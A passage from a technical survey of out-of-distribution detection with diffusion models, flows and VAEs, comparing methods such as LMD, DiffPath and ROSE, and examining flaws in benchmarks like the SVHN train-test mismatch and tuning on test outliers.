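| CIFAR-10 and the same images upside down | 0.632 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.542 |
| CelebA and the same images upside down | 0.933 | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.781 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the gain comes almost entirely from LPIPS, not from the range of noise levels, which Graham and colleagues credit. Using 100 noise levels instead of one raises the AUROC for pixel error only from 0.378 to 0.402. LPIPS uses a pretrained classifier, which adds information that the diffusion model did not learn from the familiar images.

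The results on upside-down images are more interesting than the near-perfect ones, because turning an image over leaves its colours, contrast and smoothness unchanged. A detector has to rely on how the image is arranged. The method reached an AUROC of 0.933 on upside-down faces, well above the 0.696 that DoSE reached with Glow in the same experiments. It barely beat chance on photographs mirrored left to right, at 0.505, but many mirrored photographs would look normal to a person too.

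Graham and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of six kinds of medical scan, such as head CTs and hand X-rays, and treated the other five kinds as unfamiliar. The AUROC was at least 0.993 for every model. These scans show different parts of the body or come from different machines, so the test is not demanding.

Heng and colleagues later reimplemented the method from open-source code and got much lower scores, 0.390 instead of 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 0.636 instead of 1.000 on CelebA and SVHN. They ran the network 350 times per image, far fewer than in the original, which may explain part of the drop. The 0.390 is also close to what the original paper reported using pixel error alone.

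### Masking and inpainting

Liu and colleagues remove part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. Their method, called "Lift, Map, Detect" (LMD), divides the image into an 8 × 8 checkerboard and hides half of the squares. The diffusion model fills the hidden squares, starting from noise. After each denoising step, LMD overwrites the visible squares with the original image at the matching noise level, so that the new content has to fit its surroundings. LMD does this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time. The score is the median LPIPS distance between the original and the ten reconstructions.

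LMD reached an AUROC of 0.992 when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and the same score when trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST. Over twelve such pairs it averaged 0.907, compared with 0.581 for likelihood, 0.783 for likelihood regret and 0.833 for the complexity correction. It did worse than likelihood when trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10 (0.914 against 0.974), and it reached only 0.607 when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100.

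The choice of distance again matters most. With pixel error instead of LPIPS, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN drops from 0.992 to 0.155, which is as bad as using likelihood. A model trained on animals and vehicles therefore usually restores the pixels of a house number more accurately than those of a new animal or vehicle. Features from SimCLRv2, another pretrained network, raise the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to 0.713.

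Liu and colleagues also tried adding and removing noise at a single level, 500 out of 1,000, with LPIPS as the distance. This scored 0.976 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, nearly as high as the 0.979 from 100 levels. The result supports the view that LPIPS matters more on this pair than the range of levels.

The size of the mask determines how much information remains, as k does in the hierarchical score. For a model trained on MNIST and tested on KMNIST, the AUROC was 0.923 with a 4 × 4 checkerboard, 0.984 with 8 × 8 and 0.997 with 16 × 16. Hiding a large central square gave a result slightly below chance, because too little of the character remained for the model to restore even a familiar digit. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the AUROC was at least 0.978 with every mask. An operator without examples of outliers could not tell which of these situations applied.

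### A likelihood ratio across noise levels

In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Seph Goodier and Neill Campbell keep the likelihood but correct it with a part of itself. They had noticed that a model trained on FashionMNIST predicts noise better on digits than on clothes when the noise is slight, and better on clothes when it is heavy. Their score treats the average loss at noise levels below a threshold k as a measure of background and complexity:

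CCLR(x) = (average loss below k) − (average loss over all levels)

A low value marks the image as unfamiliar. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shirt has an average loss of 0.50 below k and 0.20 overall, and a digit has 0.35 and 0.18. The digit would look more likely by overall loss, which is lower. But subtracting the overall loss from the loss below k gives 0.17 for the digit and 0.30 for the shirt, so the detector flags the digit. The calculation resembles the background correction by Ren and colleagues, but uses a single model in both roles.

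Goodier and Campbell use the absolute error of the predicted noise instead of the squared error, and give heavier noise more weight, so their loss is not a true likelihood bound. The table shows AUROCs for several thresholds, each given as a fraction of the full range of noise levels.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Overall loss | k = 1/2 | k = 1/3 | k = 1/5 | k = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
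| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.947 |

Like k in LLR^{>k}, the threshold separates detail from content, but the results depend on it far less. A hierarchical VAE trained on CIFAR-10 fails if k is 1, whereas every threshold here works.

The AUROC of 0.941 in the second row is hard to trust. Other studies found AUROCs below 0.2 for diffusion likelihood on this pair, and the same paper plots a lower average loss for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images at every noise level. A detector that flags high losses should then do worse than chance. Reversing the score would turn 0.941 into 0.059, close to the other studies' results, so the reported figure may have been computed with the score reversed. The different loss could also have changed the ranking, but that would not explain the conflict with the paper's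 own plot. The result on digits does not have this problem.

### The shape of the path to noise

All these methods train a new model for each set of familiar images, but Heng and colleagues use one model for every set, including sets it was not trained on. Their method, DiffPath, follows the deterministic path from an image to noise in ten steps and records the network's output ε̂ at each. The output describes how fast the image is changing, and the change in output from one step to the next, δ, reflects how sharply the path bends.

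The simplest version combines the squared values of δ into one number. It cannot distinguish an image from its negative, in which bright and dark are exchanged, because the two paths mirror each other, and its AUROC on this test was 0.500. The full version therefore sums the first, second and third powers of ε̂ and of δ separately, which gives six numbers per image. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to these numbers for the familiar training images then measures how common a new image's six numbers are. This version raises the AUROC to 0.994. DoSE applies the same idea to different statistics.

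The theory behind DiffPath at most suggests that the method should work. Heng and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two distributions depends on how much their ideal noise predictions differ along the path, but measuring that difference requires a separate predictor for each distribution, and DiffPath has only one. In their worked example with two Gaussians, the score depends on how far each mean lies from the origin, so two Gaussians at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin would get the same score, however far apart they were.

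The table gives AUROCs for the full version with three different training sets for the single model.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Trained on CelebA | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.910 | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.897 | 0.502 | 0.484 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.590 | 0.580 | 0.604 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
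| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 | 0.719 |
| Average of all twelve pairs | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.853 |

The ImageNet model does well on several pairs, although it had seen none of these image sets. But the best average, 0.931, depends heavily on pairs that involve faces. When CIFAR-10 is familiar and faces are unfamiliar, the CelebA model has already trained on the outliers, and the other two models do no better than guessing. An operator who doesn't know that faces will appear has no reason to choose the CelebA model.

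### Computing cost

The next table shows how many times each method runs the network for one image. The figures for the ratio follow from its published algorithm and depend on the threshold.

| Score | Network runs per image |
|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 1,000 |
| Reconstruction from 100 noise levels | 5,050 |
| Reconstruction from 25 noise levels | 1,225 |
| Ten inpaintings (LMD) | about 10,000 |
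| Ratio across noise levels | 300 to 2,100 |
| DiffPath | 10 |

Without a fast sampler, reconstruction from 100 levels would take 50,500 runs of the diffusion network. Cutting the levels to 25 lowers the AUROC by only 0.006 on average, and the reconstructions can run in parallel. Graham and colleagues think a delay of minutes may be acceptable for medical scans but not for self-driving cars. The single-sample version of LLR^{>k} needs only two passes through a much smaller network.

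### Larger models and learned features

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested a diffusion transformer far larger than these models. The transformer was trained on ImageNet, generates 256 × 256 images, and works on compressed codes instead of pixels. The paper scored images by their diffusion loss, which approximates the likelihood bound. The score failed badly on Textures, a collection of patterns such as stripes, but did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, although it had not trained on Textures.

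This shows that neither scale nor compression guarantees that the loss can detect unfamiliar images. It does not cover the other diffusion scores, but accurate reconstructions of outliers would be a problem for any method that relies on reconstructing them badly. Results on small images fit this concern. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and Textures as the unfamiliar one, Heng and colleagues measured 0.609 for likelihood, 0.598 for reconstruction from several noise levels and 0.667 for inpainting. DiffPath reached 0.923 with the CelebA model and 0.841 with the ImageNet one, so a diffusion model can carry information about textures that its loss does not capture.

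Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suspect that likelihood fails as a detector because models compute it on pixels, not because density is a poor criterion. They trained a diffusion model on the features that a ResNet-18 classifier extracts from familiar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.869, while diffusion models of pixels score about 0.52. With the sets swapped, it reached 0.731. These are large gains on two datasets that differ mainly in content.

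The classifier is probably responsible for much of the result, since it learned from class labels to separate the kinds of object in CIFAR-10. Järve and colleagues also extend Bishop's argument that a density threshold suits uniformly distributed outliers, but their proof does not show in which features real outliers would be uniform.

Another of Järve and colleagues' scores also depends on a choice of noise level. It measures the prediction error only at the noisiest level, once for each class that is likely according to the classifier. They chose that level partly because their likelihood scores had separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs more reliably near the noise end of the path, so the choice seems to have relied on examples of outliers, as the choice of k did.

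## How far the tests can be trusted, and what happens beyond small images

Researchers have tested most of these scores on a few pairs of small-image datasets, usually SVHN and CIFAR-10. A flaw in one of those datasets, or a detector tuned to it, can therefore distort much of the evidence.

### A mismatch inside SVHN

SVHN comes with an official training set of 73,257 images and a test set of 26,032. Anyone who evaluates a density model on it assumes that both are random samples from one distribution. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* checks that assumption with FID, the distance between two image sets in the feature space of a pretrained classifier:

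FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^{1/2})

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each set's features. Two samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance. The researchers therefore measured the distance between two separate samples of 10,000 training images, and then between one of those samples and 10,000 test images. The table gives averages over five random draws.

| Samples compared | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN, reshuffled |
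|---|---|---|---|
| Training and training | 3.31 | 5.20 | 3.33 |
| Training and test | 16.69 | 5.21 | 3.33 |

The two distances match for CIFAR-10, but for SVHN the second is five times the first. This difference disappears when the researchers pool all the images, shuffle them and split them again.

The mismatch has little effect on a classifier's test loss, which may be why nobody had noticed it, but it affects likelihood far more. A diffusion model and a VAE trained on the official training set both gave the test images a higher likelihood than the training images. With the reshuffled split, the training images scored slightly better, as expected. The researchers suspect that the test set covers only part of the range of the training set and contains more of its easy images.

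When SVHN is the unfamiliar set, its simpler test images may make the reversal look somewhat worse than a fair sample would. When SVHN is the familiar set, they should make likelihood look like a better detector than it is. A typicality test that takes its reference value from the training images would also compare familiar test images with the wrong average. But the mismatch cannot explain the 2018 finding, because digits also receive higher likelihoods than clothes, a comparison that does not involve SVHN.

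### Changing the brightness

A detector can also depend on a property of the test images that nobody meant to test. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect SVHN images at nine levels of brightness. They used the background ratio by Ren and colleagues with four ways of corrupting the training images for the background model. The original way replaces random pixels. The other three blur the image, respectively by applying a Gaussian filter, keeping only the strongest frequencies, and dropping the 28 weakest components of each colour channel's singular value decomposition (SVD). The table shows AUROCs at five of the nine levels, where 1 is normal brightness, and includes the researchers' own score, ROSE.

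| Score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, SVD blur | 0.296 | 0.874 | 0.913 | 0.880 | 0.749 |
| Ratio, frequency blur | 0.653 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.886 |
| Ratio, Gaussian blur | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.638 | 0.312 |
| Ratio, random pixels | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.208 | 0.457 |
| ROSE | 0.809 | 0.861 | 0.907 | 0.934 | 0.965 |

At normal brightness, the three blurred background models and ROSE look about equally good. But with the same image content, the ratio with SVD blur falls to 0.296 on dark house numbers, and the ratio with Gaussian blur falls to 0.312 on bright ones.

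ROSE measures how much the trained weights would have to change if the new image joined the training data. Retraining for every image would take far too long, so the researchers use an approximation:

S(x) = s(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ s(x)

Here s(x) is the gradient of the image's log-likelihood with respect to the weights, and F is the average of s sᵀ over the training images. Suppose a model has a single weight and its training gradients have a root-mean-square size of 2, so F is 4. An image with a gradient of 2 then scores 1, and an image with a gradient of 6 scores 9. ROSE computes S separately for each layer, standardises it using the training images, and takes the largest value. The idea is close to likelihood regret, but ROSE needs no refitting. It processed about 110 images per second, compared with about 2.5 for likelihood regret. It also works with flows.

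On the house numbers in SVHN, a detector that trains a network to distinguish images from SVD-blurred copies was more stable than ROSE, never falling below 0.944 at any brightness. On CelebA faces, however, it dropped to 0.075 at 0.4 of normal brightness, while ROSE stayed above 0.77 at every brightness. A comparison on SVHN alone would therefore have favoured the detector that fails on faces.

ROSE also does poorly on some pairs of image sets. It scored 0.526 for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on LSUN scenes, and 0.562 for a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. The Glow score used only one type of layer. Using all the layers raised it to 0.733 but lowered the results on most other image sets.

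The comparison with earlier methods is also unreliable. For their main comparison, Choi, Yoon and colleagues chose the settings of the background ratio that worked best on MNIST, one of their own test sets. With those settings, the ratio scored 0.050 for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, whereas earlier studies had measured 0.265 with a VAE and 0.930 with PixelCNN++. A baseline's published score may therefore depend more on the tuning and the model than on the method.

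### Tuning on the outliers in the test

A detector tuned on some images from an outlier collection and tested on others from it may only have learned to recognise that collection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* measures how much difference this makes for detectors that use a classifier's features. Each detector was fitted twice, once on half of the outlier collection used in the test and once on other collections only. Both versions were then tested on the other half. The table gives average AUROCs, with each row allowing the fitting more freedom than the row above.

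| What the fitting could adjust | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, other collections | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| 13 weights | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| One weight per feature | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

In the usual check on CIFAR-100, a detector fitted with one weight per feature appears to do 0.137 better than an unfitted one, but on a new dataset this kind of detector does 0.061 worse than the unfitted one.

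The gap depends more on whether the detector's inputs show which familiar class an image resembles than on the number of weights. A network with about 140,000 weights, using the same 13 inputs as the third row, showed a smaller gap than the linear rule on all the features. House numbers, for instance, might tend to fall near one particular class, and a detector could learn that pattern without learning anything about other outliers. To test this, the researchers gave one detector an image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order and another the same distances sorted by size. The gap was consistently larger with the fixed order, which identifies the class each distance belongs to.

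Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results. This is reassuring for simple scores, but less so for the k of a hierarchical VAE, because the wrong value can reverse the ranking.

### Near outliers

Near outliers resemble the familiar images in texture and complexity, so a detector has to distinguish them by content. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that separates near outliers from far ones. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar set, the near outliers come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones from MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have very similar low-level statistics because both are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. The benchmark excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR sets.

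Pixel likelihood hardly beats chance on CIFAR-100, whether it comes from a flow or a diffusion model. Heng and colleagues suggest that this is because a density model only has to fit the data as a whole, whereas a classifier has to learn the fine details that separate one class from another. The classifier's advantage depends on labels, which an unconditional density model does not need.

Some newer diffusion scores do much better. *DUO* (2026) reports 0.876 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, slightly below EigenScore's 0.880, while most other diffusion methods stayed close to chance. With the sets swapped, DUO scored highest among the diffusion methods, but only 0.657. The swapped test is harder because the familiar set now has a hundred classes, and many more of them resemble a new kind of animal or vehicle.

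The table compares DUO with classifier-based detectors from OpenOOD. Each figure is the average of the AUROCs on the two near outlier sets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 familiar | CIFAR-100 familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.803 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the classes | 0.842 | 0.587 |
| Classifier with outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.883 |
| DUO | 0.914 | 0.756 |

DUO beats Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 but loses to it on CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough, because the two papers may not have used exactly the same images. Outlier exposure does best, but its training outliers came from ImageNet classes and Tiny ImageNet is also drawn from ImageNet, so some of its lead may come from recognising ImageNet images.

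Even the baseline scores are uncertain. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists an AUROC of 0.736 for Glow on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, far above the 0.52 in earlier studies. The paper's own method, which reconstructs features instead of pixels, reached 0.875.

### Detectors on large photographs

ImageNet photographs are a harder test of these results. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) ran the diffusion reconstruction method by Graham and colleagues with ImageNet as the familiar set. The method had originally done very well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but here its AUROC averaged about 0.49 over four outlier datasets, no better than guessing.

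Detectors built on classifiers do better, but none is best in every test. In OpenOOD, a method called ASH, which reshapes a classifier's internal activations, reached an AUROC of 0.957 on far outliers and 0.782 on near ones with a ResNet-50. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested ASH on the same outlier collections with another classifier, Swin-T, and its average AUROC dropped to 0.454, against 0.825 for the softmax baseline. Classifier-based detectors can therefore also reverse the ranking, as density models do. The paper's own score had an average FPR95 of 39%, against 58% for the softmax baseline, but its FPR95 was still 70% on the hardest collection.

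The benchmark also has limits. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, which makes it hard to say which outliers are close in meaning, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet outliers by how difficult detectors found them. Detectors therefore score low on near outliers partly because of how that group was defined. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also provide separate outliers for tuning, which is clearly better than tuning on the test images. For ImageNet, however, those outliers come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test sets.

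The benchmark also tests whether detectors can ignore changes such as blur. In this setting, which the researchers call full-spectrum detection, a blurred dog still counts as familiar if dogs are a familiar class. Every method they tested performed significantly worse in this setting. Some earlier tests instead rewarded methods for detecting such changes. For example, the flow-based SITN score was credited with detecting JPEG compression, which would be a false alarm here. A hierarchical score that ignores low-level changes could have an advantage, although Havtorn and colleagues did not test this.

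### Why tables of data rarely show the reversal

Plain likelihood does much better on tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained NICE, a simple constant-volume flow, on all 47 tabular datasets in the public benchmark ADBench. They trained it on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. They compared its likelihood with 13 other detectors and averaged the results over ten runs.

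The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, ahead of 0.836 for the next best method. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it scored 0.465 and eight of the 13 rivals also fell below 0.5. Plain likelihood even beat the typicality test. All these averages are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on the test data. But they kept those settings the same across all 47 datasets rather than tuning them to each set of anomalies.

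Their formal definition of a reversal is narrower than a low AUROC. More than a certain share of the rivals must beat the flow, and every rival that beats it must do so by more than a set margin. One narrow win can therefore rule out a dataset. If 12 rivals won by 0.4 and one won by 0.001, the dataset would not count as a reversal. This made no difference in practice, since no rival beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset.

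Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is the number of dimensions, because the advantage that simple outliers get from low entropy adds up over the values of an input. Suppose the advantage per value averages 0.1 nats, with a standard deviation of 1, and is independent across values. Over 20 values, the total advantage averages 2 nats with a standard deviation of 4.5, which gives an AUROC of about 0.33. Over 3,072 values, it averages 307 nats with a standard deviation of 55, and the AUROC is practically zero.

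They tested this by reducing images to a smaller set of roughly independent components and training a flow on those. The table gives the AUROC of the flow's likelihood.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
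| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

With fewer components, every result moves towards 0.5, including the one good result. Low dimension therefore weakens the reversal but does not remove it, since all three reversed pairs still score below 0.5 with 30 components. Low dimension can explain why likelihood seldom fails badly on tabular data, but not why it does well there.

The other explanation is that the columns of a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues estimate how many dimensions the data occupy and divide by the number of values in each example. The ratio is 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, but 0.70 and 0.81 for the tabular datasets magicgamma and waveform. A flow gives smooth images high likelihoods because it can predict pixels from their neighbours, and weakly related columns allow less of this prediction.

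The evidence that this ratio determines where likelihood works is weaker. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow did not finish in the top two, 82% had a ratio below 0.5, but that means little without the same figure for the other 19. The flow did well on 512 features extracted from CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.953, even though the ratio there is only about 0.045. The features probably matter more than the ratio, since they leave out much of the pixel detail that makes likelihood unreliable.

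Plain likelihood is therefore a reasonable first choice for tables with tens of loosely related columns. This describes the credit card data, on which a single VAE did well, but not the bacterial DNA. Likelihood also works on its own for images if the outliers are more varied than the familiar data, because an image's many dimensions then make detection easier rather than harder.

### Text and medical scans

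Most language models are autoregressive models of words or word fragments (tokens), so they assign a likelihood to any document. Perplexity is a per-token measure of that likelihood. If a document's negative log-likelihood averages b bits per token, its perplexity is 2^b. Both likelihood and perplexity depend on how predictable the language is and on whether the subject is familiar.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) corrects for this by comparing two versions of one model, before and after fine-tuning on the familiar texts. In logarithms, the comparison is

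log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

In an invented example, a model is fine-tuned on legal documents. A 200-token contract takes 600 bits to encode under the base model and 450 under the tuned one. A 50-token nursery rhyme takes 100 bits under the base model and 105 under the tuned one. Under the tuned model, the rhyme has a perplexity of 4.3 and the contract 4.8, so perplexity makes the rhyme look more familiar. The log-likelihood ratio, which is the base model's bits minus the tuned model's, is +150 bits for the contract and −5 for the rhyme, so it correctly ranks the contract as more familiar.

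The base model serves as the background model in the ratio by Ren and colleagues, without the need to corrupt data or train a second network. It is also a more sensible guess about outliers than the uniform density behind Bishop's threshold, since random strings of letters look nothing like the texts a user might submit. But the guess is still too broad for some cases. If the likely outliers are legal documents from another country, a model of all human language represents them poorly, and fine-tuning may have raised the probability it assigns to them too.

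Pretrained features are also an alternative for text. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) uses a language model without fine-tuning to measure how far a document's features lie from those of familiar documents. It reports an FPR95 of 0% in most tests where the outliers came from a different domain, better than the same approach after fine-tuning. However, outliers from a different domain are easy to detect. On the text features in ADBench, the flow used by Kim and colleagues reached only 0.759 on news articles (agnews) and 0.501 on film reviews (imdb), and none of the deep detectors they compared it with exceeded 0.54 on the reviews.

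The medical tests by Graham and colleagues have the same limitation, since their diffusion models only had to tell one kind of scan from another. A hospital would more often need to detect a near outlier, such as a head CT that shows an unfamiliar disease. It might also want the detector to accept an ordinary head CT from a new scanner, but a score that reacts to low-level statistics could easily flag that scan.
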